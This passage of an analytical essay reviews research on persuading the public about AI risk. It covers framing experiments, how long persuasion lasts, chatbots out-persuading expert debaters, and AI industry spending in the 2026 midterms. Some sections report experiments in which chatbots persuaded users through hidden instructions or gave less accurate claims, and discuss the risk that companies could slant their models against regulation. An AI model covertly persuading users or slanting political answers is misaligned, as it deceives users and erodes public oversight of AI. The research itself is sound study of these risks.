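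The first result is lopsided enough to take seriously, even with a sample of only forty people. If everyone who changed their answer had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur only about once in 80 tries. The rise in the main round is weaker evidence, because a gap like the one between 20% and 15% would occur by chance about once in 14 tries. The first result is weak as a comparison between rounds, because AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see counter-arguments and the rounds may have differed in other ways.

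The counter-arguments also came last, with no reply. One reader of the results suggested adding a response to each, which might bring the estimates back up. Campaigners who debate in public would presumably respond, so the first round measures the effect of rebuttals that go unanswered. Most experiments on AI danger have a similar limitation, because they test warnings without a rebuttal.

One of the 11 arguments was a decoy. It was introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It ranked third from last at raising people's estimates but third from the top for being compelling. Participants may have meant that it was a good argument about music, but either way, their ratings were a poor guide to what changed their minds. This is a problem for picking strong frames by asking people which ones they find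 persuasive, as Chong and Druckman did and as Trippenbach and colleagues did when they ranked 18 messages about AI.

The answer format also affected people's estimates. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because they couldn't find the same spot again. People who chose from buttons with ranges such as "less than 1%" and "1–5%" gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything, and seeing those options may have made low numbers seem more acceptable. Because the format made that much difference, an average shift of 1.3 points is weak evidence of what people believe.

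The least effective argument was that experts take the risk seriously. It gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction, but participants' own estimates averaged 24%. As another reader pointed out, many participants therefore had reason to lower their estimates toward the experts'.

### One politician, both sides

Battiston and colleagues ran a far larger test in the United States, Germany and Italy. They used optimistic, pessimistic and balanced statements from an invented politician, and the balanced one combined the hopes and fears of the other two. The optimistic statement lowered the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 2.6 percentage points, and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. The balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points, close to the 4.1 expected if the two effects simply added up. The fears had a larger effect than the hopes, so the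 two sides did not fully cancel out.

After the question on intervention, participants could choose one of three Change.org petitions to sign, each matching one of the statements, or choose none. In the control group, 45% said they would sign one. The table shows how each statement changed answers compared with the control group, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

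| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition | Optimistic petition | Balanced petition | Pessimistic petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | −1.3* | +0.6* | −2.3 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | −3.4 | +1.3* | −1.4* |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8* | −0.9* | +0.8* | +0.9* |

People who read the balanced statement were more likely than the control group to want intervention but less likely to say they would sign anything. The pessimistic statement had the largest effect on demand for intervention and no clear effect on willingness to sign. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad, because willingness to sign fell only when the politician said something hopeful about AI.

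The fall came mainly from people who had no clear opinion about AI's effect on jobs beforehand. In a follow-up survey, people associated the balanced petition with less anger and fear than the other two. If hearing both sides makes people less angry, the fall would fit Social Change Lab's finding that anger predicts action. But Battiston and colleagues did not test whether reduced anger caused the fall.

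Saying yes to a petition in a survey is easier than signing one. Across all groups, about 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did when a link to Change.org appeared at the end. The researchers wanted to put the link next to the question, but the polling company did not allow it, and some people may have lost interest before they reached it. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers could not match signatures to statements, so nobody knows whether the statements affected real signing. If the effect shrank in proportion to the total, a three-point fall in the share of people willing to sign would become a fall of about 0.2 points in the share who signed.

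The experiment probably overstates the effect a speech would have in real life. Participants could not continue until they had correctly answered questions about the statement they had read. The effects were about twice as large among those who made fewer than three mistakes. Attention therefore seems to matter a great deal, and few voters follow a politician's speech that closely.

The results also varied between countries. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced Americans' willingness to sign by about five points, but the drops in Germany and Italy were small enough to be due to chance. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 11 points in Italy, 6 in the United States and 3 in Germany. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences between countries overall, so the variation may be partly due to chance, but it is still a reason to be cautious about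 predicting American politics from the three-country average.

### Why parties might avoid AI, and whether they do

Battiston and colleagues wanted to explain why politicians talk so little about an issue that worries so many voters. They searched party leaders' Facebook posts from 2020 to November 2025 and the main parties' most recent election programmes in the three countries, and found little about AI or automation in either. The Italian programmes are weak evidence because they date from the 2022 election, before the release of ChatGPT.

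They argue that a populist party would gain little from an extreme position on AI, because parties look for issues that divide voters sharply and the statements about AI drew people toward the middle. For traditional parties of the left and right, they argue, the difficulty is that talk of AI's dangers does not clearly raise support for the redistribution or regulation they would usually offer. They add that parties don't know which voters to court, because nobody knows yet who will gain and who will lose from AI in the long run.

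Parties did not stay quiet about data centres in the American midterm campaign of 2026, which tested this account soon after the paper appeared. According to MPR News (2026), mentions of data centres in campaign ads rose from a handful in January to 62 in June and about 164 in August. MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers* put the total at 15,000 airings and $7.6 million by about the start of September. Democrats accounted for 73% of the spending. Sherrod Brown, a Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, had spent $2.4 million on such ads, the most of any advertiser recorded by AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising. Republicans also used the issue. Tom Tiffany, who was running for governor of Wisconsin, nicknamed a Democratic opponent "Data center David Crowley".

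Data centres are only one part of AI, and the ads were mostly about issues such as water and electricity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Texas ad that opens with someone asking a chatbot why their electric bill is going up. Voters can see who loses when local electric bills rise, so Battiston and colleagues' point about uncertainty may explain why candidates chose to focus on data centres rather than job loss or superintelligence.

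Their claim that parties need a divisive issue is weaker. In a June poll that MPR News cited, two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans said they would oppose a data centre in their community. Both parties still used the issue by accusing their opponents of being on the wrong side of it. Candidates could do the same with superintelligence if a rival had, for example, voted against safety testing.

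The issue was also still minor. Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) analysed Senate ads up to 2 August and found that immigration and policing were the most common subjects for both parties. Each appeared in 29% to 38% of a party's airings.

This campaign also gives a rough idea of how AI messages compete outside an experiment. Data centres had prominent defenders, including President Trump, who argued that communities should welcome them for their jobs, investment and strategic value, as Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported. Yet Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that public opinion had shifted from cautious optimism to a largely negative view, with concerns that crossed party lines. One possible explanation, based on Chong and Druckman's work, is that higher bills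 are a stronger frame than jobs and strategic value. But people see their bills with or without ads, so the ads may have followed opinion more than they shaped it.

### Organised doubt

The industry's side might do better with a different message: that the science is too unsettled to justify regulation yet. Tobacco companies took this approach in the 1950s in response to evidence that smoking causes cancer, and they did not have to convince anyone that cigarettes were healthy. Makers of fossil fuels and industrial chemicals later copied them.

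In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, warned that AI companies could do the same with superintelligence. He explained that AI was increasingly important to corporate profits, which gave companies both a motive to avoid regulation and the money to campaign against it. At the time there were "only hints" of such behaviour.

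Baum thought spreading doubt might work even better for AI companies than it had for tobacco companies. Many of the people best placed to judge the danger are building the technology, which gives them a conflict of interest. Scepticism about superintelligence was also already common among computer scientists, so a company could quote experts who sincerely held that view without paying anyone to express it. Some of the largest AI companies also run the search engines and social networks through which people learn about the world. Finally, it is unusually hard to settle whether superintelligence is dangerous, because nobody can safely build one to find out.

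That last difficulty also makes organised doubt hard to recognise. Tobacco companies disputed strong evidence, whereas the evidence on superintelligence leaves room for honest disagreement. Baum distinguished scepticism meant to improve understanding from scepticism that people use to block a policy, but the same statement from the same scientist can serve both purposes. Campaigners who treat every sceptic as a lobbyist would be wrong about many of them, and would give the public a reason to distrust the campaigners.

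Events since 2018 fit the prediction only in part. The industry has spent heavily on politics through its super PACs, but Political Bytes (2026) reported in February that their election ads rarely mentioned AI and focused on issues such as immigration and health care. Ads like these help elect friendly candidates without changing what people think about superintelligence. The industry was not clearly good at public argument either. A Republican operative told Axios that data centre companies were on the defensive and that their communications teams "don't know how to fight".

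The leaders of several major AI companies have also warned publicly that the technology could be catastrophic, which tobacco executives did not do about cigarettes. Baum had noted that companies might express concern to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment. Still, the warnings make some kinds of doubt harder to spread. A company that tells investors it is close to building superintelligence can't easily tell voters that superintelligence is impossible. It could more plausibly say that its own systems are safe, or that a less careful rival would build superintelligence first.

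None of the experiments with favourable messages tested how this kind of doubt affects support for a law. The mock article, the text on energy and the politician's optimistic statement all described AI's benefits, and they reduced demand for rules slightly or not at all. People can believe that AI will cure diseases and still want someone to check it. A message disputing the arguments that AI is dangerous could have a different effect. The closest thing to a test is AI Impacts' first round, in which three people lowered their estimate for every one who raised it.

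If companies did spread false claims, correcting them later might not undo the harm. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* describes experiments in which people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire, then learned that there had been no chemicals. They told the researchers that the chemicals were absent, but still named them as the cause when they retold the story. The paper therefore recommends stopping false claims before they spread, for instance by briefing journalists and public figures whom others listen to. Campaigners have reason to prevent exaggerated warnings from their own side too, since these can also stay in people's minds after they are corrected.

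## How long persuasion lasts, and what AI chatbots add

A campaign for a law needs the effects of its messages to last until officials decide. After Dana read a warning in a news story, the chance that Dana would support a halt to work on superintelligence rose from 37% to 71%. A month later, it had fallen to 50%. The gain had shrunk from 34 percentage points to 13, so the durability of the effect, meaning the share of the gain that remained, was about 38%.

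### Asking the same people again

To measure durability, researchers contact the participants in an experiment again, days or months later, and repeat the questions without repeating the message. They contact the control group again too, and compare the gap between the two groups with the gap they found at first:

durability = later effect / immediate effect

Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, argues for reporting the ratio of the later effect to the initial one, rather than only whether the later effect is statistically significant. In one earlier experiment that Coppock cites, framing a bill around special interests raised support for it by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 points ten days later. Only about half of the participants returned, so the later effect could have been due to chance. Someone who checked only for significance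 would conclude that the effect had disappeared, although the best estimate is that 58% of it remained.

Coppock ran 18 experiments with follow-ups, most of them on a website where people do small paid tasks. On average, roughly half of the original effect remained after about ten days. The effects of new information lasted longer than those of framing, which fits the idea that framing alone gives people no new reasons. Coppock chose many of the experiments because they had produced large effects before, so the effects of weaker messages may fade differently.

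Results from other follow-up studies vary considerably. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment*, told Americans where the parties stood on five policy issues and found that about half of the cues' influence remained after three days. *Do Corrective Effects Last?* reports that corrections of false beliefs about immigration had a detectable effect for up to four weeks, and that repeating the corrections made the effect last longer.

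Some of the longest follow-ups come from experiments with AI chatbots. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) questioned 2,782 people again five to ten months after they had discussed policies with an AI or a human. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The remaining 0.4 points could easily be due to chance. The AI's small remaining effect is useful evidence against a demand effect, because people who had only been trying to please the researchers would have had little reason to keep doing so for months.

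Changes in feelings may fade faster than changes in policy opinions. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that Democrats felt warmer toward Republicans after a five-minute chat with a bot about how Republicans think, but that most of the gain disappeared within a week.

Nobody appears to have surveyed the audience of an AI-risk message again weeks or months later. Existential Risk Observatory acknowledged that its 2023 study of articles and videos covered only short-term effects, and Kestin and Soares polled their Harvard audience anonymously, just before and after the event. Any estimate of how long the effect of a warning about superintelligence lasts must therefore be based on research about other subjects. Warnings that tell people something new might have longer-lasting effects than most messages, but this is a guess.

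### One advertisement, eight weeks later

A simple formula shows how much durability matters to a national campaign. Let *r* be the share of the public that a message reaches, *e* its immediate effect on those people, *t* the time since they saw it, and *h* the half-life, meaning the time in which half the effect fades. Then

shift in public support = *r* × *e* × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Suppose an advertisement reaches 20% of adults and raises support among them by 6.7 points, as much as Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement about jobs raised demand for political intervention. National support rises by 0.2 × 6.7 = 1.34 points at first. If the effect has a half-life of two weeks, the gain falls to 0.67 points after two weeks and 0.08 points after eight.

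If the campaign repeats the advertisement every week and the effects simply add up, each new advertisement adds 1.34 points to the roughly 71% of the existing gain that survives the week. The total rises until the weekly loss equals the weekly addition. The gain is then 1.34 / (1 − 0.71), or about 4.6 points, just after each advertisement and about 3.2 points just before the next. The campaign gets most of the way to that level in eight weeks, but it has to keep running the advertisement to stay there.

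The table shows the same campaign with half-lives based on the follow-ups above. All shifts are in percentage points.

| Half-life | Basis | One message, after eight weeks | Weekly messages, level just after each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Tappin and Hewitt: party cues | Under 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 10 days | Coppock: 18 experiments | 0.03 | 3.5 |
| 2 weeks | Assumption in the example | 0.08 | 4.6 |
| 3 weeks | Hackenburg and colleagues: chatbot conversations | 0.21 | 6.5 |

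For a single message, the half-life of its persuasive effect matters most. Doubling the number of people reached doubles the total effect left after eight weeks, but doubling the half-life from two weeks to four quadruples it.

The most doubtful assumption about a repeated campaign is that the effects of each viewing add up. If the same fifth of the public sees every advertisement, a national gain of 4.6 points means a gain of 23 points among those people, which would require the tenth viewing to work as well as the first. By then, most people have probably understood the point or decided that they disagree.

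The formula may also be wrong about how the effect fades. With a half-life of three weeks, practically nothing would remain after ten months, yet about 14% of the AI's effect survived in the longest follow-up. Persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and then slowly. If 14% of the advertisement's effect never faded, the gain after eight weeks would be 0.26 points instead of 0.08. But then, if the effects of weekly advertisements simply added up, they would permanently raise support by almost 10 points in a year and keep raising it every year after that, which is hard to believe.

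Because persuasion fades, opponents can outweigh a strong message with a weaker one sent later. Suppose an industry advertisement lowers support by 2.6 points, as Battiston and colleagues' optimistic statement did, and reaches the same 20% of adults eight weeks after the campaigners' only advertisement. It would lower national support by 0.52 points, more than the 0.08 points remaining from the campaigners' advertisement.

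### AI against champion debaters

A chatbot can respond to a person's particular doubts, which an advertisement cannot. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message the model had written. Giving the model personal information about the participant increased the average shift in opinion by less than one point. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked better, raising the average shift from 8.3 points to 10.6. However, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

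The 2026 comparison tested whether skilled human persuaders could do as well as AI chatbots. Participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

Randomly chosen members of the public shifted opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 6.9, and the 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen their issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and earned more if they persuaded better, but the AI systems still beat them by 4.6 points. When 43 of the debaters came back after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their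 place, they closed only part of the gap.

The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write messages as short as the debaters' and send them as slowly. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can supply. Accuracy mattered much less, since false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were false.

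This is a problem for a debate about superintelligence because few people can check what they hear. A chatbot could give someone dozens of reasons for or against a ban in 15 minutes, and the person might feel well informed even if the reasons were unsound.

### From agreement to a signature

AI can also move people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They counted people as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and submitted the form. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic.

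The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Across versions of the chatbot, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on signing. Telling the AI to focus on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still added 16 points. Letting the AI combine all the other strategies added nearly 24.

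The AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, but most of the people it prompted to act were already supporters. This could help campaigners for AI regulation more than their opponents, because large majorities already favour safety rules but few of those people do anything about it. Fading also matters less for action than for opinion, because a signature stays on the petition even if the signer has lost enthusiasm by the next month.

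It is less certain whether chatbots can prompt further action. In the comparison with human persuaders, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, three times the increase from talking with a professional canvasser. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what people gave. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot can get people to do something demanding, such as attending a series of meetings about AI policy.

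### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk with a persuader. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it tries to persuade them without saying so.

Researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to it, some participants received a version with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others kept an ordinary version. At the end of the eight-week experiment, some of the people with the ordinary version had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

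| Type of persuasion | Shift in attitudes | Shift in a hypothetical vote |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden arguments | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points (95% interval 16.9 to 24.9) |

The vote is estimated from whether people supported a payment of $1,500 a month. The interval for hidden persuasion includes zero, so the true effect on votes could be zero or a few points.

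The main difficulty was getting the subject into conversations. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money, yet after five weeks only a third of the people with the secretly instructed chatbot had encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% still never encountered the subject, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations.

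Low exposure explains only part of the gap. The estimated effect on people who did receive the hidden arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities were no more persuaded. The chatbot typically devoted 54 words to basic income in a conversation with hidden arguments, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing probably contributed too, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the hidden arguments were weeks old. The estimated effect was larger among people who had given the chatbot an opportunity in the last 24 hours (0.14 standard deviations) than among those who had done so in the last week (0.09). These groups may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with a fading effect.

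The finding that more exposure made no difference also counts against simply adding up effects, as in the advertising example, at least for brief mentions of a subject.

Participants who used the secretly instructed version of the chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would probably lose more customers.

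A determined company might still persuade people more effectively than the researchers did in this experiment. They told their chatbot to be restrained and did not train it specifically to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. But the researchers paid people to use the chatbot often and picked a subject on which few Americans have firm views, both of which should have made persuasion easier.

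### What a warning can do

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this disclosure helps. They had 1,500 British adults talk with the same persuasive chatbot and varied only what people saw on screen before and during the chat.

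Without any label, the chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100. With a prominent label identifying it as AI, the shift was 13.1 points. When the screen also displayed the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose, the shift fell to 6.3 points. The plain label probably failed to reduce the shift because almost everyone in all three groups already knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the researchers had presented the conversation to all of them as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

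A warning can reduce a chatbot's influence on people's attitudes without revealing the chatbot's specific instructions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warnings cut the change in attitudes by about 48%, without significantly reducing people's trust in AI generally. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference.

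Warnings can also protect mistaken beliefs. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, asked ChatGPT to correct popular misconceptions about economics, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves, while remaining truthful. ChatGPT was 28% less persuasive when people were told beforehand that it was biased against their party. They wrote more and argued back more often, and the share who completely gave up their misconception fell from 34% to 22%. A politician could use the same tactic to discredit accurate information about AI.

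These three experiments measured attitudes right after the conversation, so nobody knows whether a warning still helps after people have seen it many times. People may learn to ignore it, as they ignore cookie notices.

### When the product has a stake in the law

Unlike tobacco companies, AI companies sell a product that can itself argue against regulation, and people already ask it about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their comparison of AI with expert humans that a company could influence a political contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for. If campaigners for a ban on superintelligence and their opponents both relied on the same model, and it argued eloquently for one side but gave the other a cautious summary, the contest would be unfair despite their equal access.

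The fear is that a company could quietly turn its users against a law that would restrict it. None of these experiments focused on such a law, and none provides evidence that a company has tried this. The nearest real case that Velez and colleagues describe occurred in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The incident shows that a widely used chatbot can start pushing a political claim on people who never asked about it, and that a clumsy attempt can be very easy to notice.

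A more careful attempt would be limited by how many voters it could reach. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, which show that about 5.75% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and only 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. In the formula, the effect *e* of an open conversation can be large, but its reach *r* is small. If open conversations moved 2% of voters by 21 points, national support would shift by about 0.4 points. Hidden persuasion with an effect of one point would have to reach 40% of voters to produce the same shift. That shift could decide a very close vote, but it would barely change an 80% majority for safety testing.

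A chatbot might shift views on superintelligence more easily than views on basic income. Users might naturally ask an AI system whether AI is dangerous, and could take its answer as expert opinion. The company would then not need to find a way to raise the subject, and a reassuring answer would not look like a political message. An experiment could test this by giving one group of users a chatbot that plays down the danger when asked, a second group one that stresses it, and a control group one that sets out the disagreement among researchers. Months later, all three groups would answer questions about a ban on superintelligence.

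A campaign group could run its own persuasive AI without an AI company's permission. In the 2025 experiments, a small model with freely available weights became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one after the researchers added a system that picked its most convincing replies. The group would still have to get people to talk to its chatbot, whereas AI companies' chatbots already have hundreds of millions of users.

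Outsiders can check for some kinds of manipulation. Hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could regularly ask each major chatbot the same questions about AI laws and look for sudden changes in the answers. This would have a good chance of catching a new secret instruction. It would be less useful against a slant that predated the first audit, because auditors would have to decide what a balanced answer about superintelligence is, and experts disagree about that.

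## From public demand to votes and laws, and how long it takes

A view that 70% of voters hold can still decide very few votes. Suppose 70% want strict limits on advanced AI and 30% oppose them, but only 2% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents would choose a candidate based on this issue. A candidate who backs the limits gains 1.4 votes per hundred voters (70 × 0.02) and loses 1.5 (30 × 0.05). The result is a slight net loss because a larger share of the opponents vote on the issue.

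Candidates also have to differ on AI for it to affect how people vote. If both promise safety testing, even a voter who cares about nothing else has no reason to prefer either.

### How many voters put AI first

In May 2026, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts which issue Congress should make its top priority, and 1% chose AI. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% called AI the biggest issue facing the country and 3% the second biggest. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,554 adults to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. Among registered voters, 29% named an economic issue. AI fell short of the 4% an issue needed to appear in the published results.

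When Navigator let people pick five issues in October, 21% included AI. AI was therefore on many voters' lists but at the top of very few. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in January, but found that it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue.

Congressional staff had noticed that voters ranked AI low. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. Legislators whose staff hold this view have little reason to fear losing their seats over AI, even if polls show support for regulation.

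In an experiment reported in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked nearly 6,200 Americans whether a candidate's position on AI made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. The candidate was a Democrat or a Republican and held one randomly chosen position: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. Support for liability helped candidates of both parties. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about the other two positions, but Republicans disliked them in several of the states that the researchers studied closely.

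Toscano and Stone themselves advise being skeptical of what people say about switching votes. The question also drew attention to AI and gave almost no other information about the candidate. Voters in a real election also know about prices, immigration and the president. The experiment is better evidence of which positions are popular than of how many votes they change.

### Who paid for the AI campaign

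The 2026 midterm elections were the first in which the AI industry spent heavily, and it spent on both sides. Two networks supplied most of the money.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, under one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known funders | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic |
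| Money received | $125 million | $40 million from Anthropic |
| Group for Democratic voters | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Group for Republican voters | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |

The sums come from *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). The two columns are not quite comparable, because Anthropic's $40 million went to Public First Action, a non-profit that funds super PACs but also does other work. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money not be spent on elections, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network. The non-profit does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot fully trace who paid for its side's advertisements.

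AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). That is a large sum for one industry, but less than 1% of the at least $11 billion spent on political advertising in this election cycle.

### Advertisements that did not mention AI

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups praised or attacked President Trump depending on the audience.

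The successes and failures of such advertisements provide little evidence of whether voters accept the industry's arguments, because most voters never heard those arguments from the super PACs.

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on advanced AI, came second to Micah Lasher. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks.

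Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted safeguards could choose either candidate, which makes the result less clearly a victory for Leading the Future than it looks. In addition, the side that spent nearly twice as much lost. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). If so, the industry may have drawn more attention to an issue on which it was unpopular.

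Both networks were more cautious after that. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

### Who won

Democrats took control of both chambers of Congress. The most the AI industry spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those Public First backed for wanting stronger safeguards. A national swing against Republicans explains that pattern better than voters' judgement on AI policy does.

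Other tallies combine AI with cryptocurrency. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side the two industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But crypto groups supplied about $170 million of the $250 million, including most of the money in the most expensive races.

Success rates can also overstate a group's influence over voters. Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, advertised a 92% success rate, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A super PAC that gives to candidates who are sure to win may still gain their goodwill, which is useful when they write laws, but its success rate doesn't measure its power over voters.

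### A data-centre election or an affordability election

Voters clearly favoured restrictions on data centres. Alex Lundry tracked every local measure on the subject, and *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that the side favouring restrictions won 46 of 47, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Other outlets count 41 measures, with data centres losing 40. About three-quarters of voters in NBC's exit poll opposed a data centre in their community, according to *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026). The Democrats who won the governorships of Georgia, Ohio and Texas had promised moratoriums on new data centres.

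Commentators disagree about how much this affected the other races. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that a majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue for them. Lundry argues that the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part of that issue voters could see. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that in the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters, about four in ten called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

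These polls are compatible because someone can have several top issues but only one most important issue, and a voter worried about an electricity bill can name both data centres and the economy. Lundry's interpretation fits the advertising better. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found messages about "tech accountability" in 136 races, most often blaming technology companies for the cost of living or corruption. Democratic campaigns used these messages more than four times as often as Republican ones.

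Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep using such messages, takes their wide use as evidence that they work, since campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them. The inference is reasonable, but a message that tests well may still win a party few extra votes. The group found the messages in every governor's race rated a toss-up, so there is no toss-up race without them to use as a comparison.

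*How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Newsweek analysis in which the strongest supporters of faster data-centre construction were the most likely to lose their seats. If most of them were Republicans, the national swing against their party would have produced the same pattern even if data centres had no effect on votes. A fairer test would compare Republicans who took different positions on construction in districts that voted similarly in 2024.

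The local measures are better evidence, because people voted directly on the subject. Ohio also provides a rough test of persuasion. Build American AI, the industry-backed non-profit, had made Ohio one of the first three states in its campaign for data centres, yet all 21 of the state's local measures went against data centres. The campaign clearly failed to win over most voters, though it may have narrowed the margins, and its advertisements may not have reached many of these towns.

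Opinion had moved quickly before the vote. According to Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026), the share of Americans who opposed a data centre within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. Pew has recorded a smaller change in general concern about AI over five years. People can therefore quickly change their minds about AI's effects, although this shift followed visible building sites and rising bills as well as messaging.

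### Data centres and superintelligence

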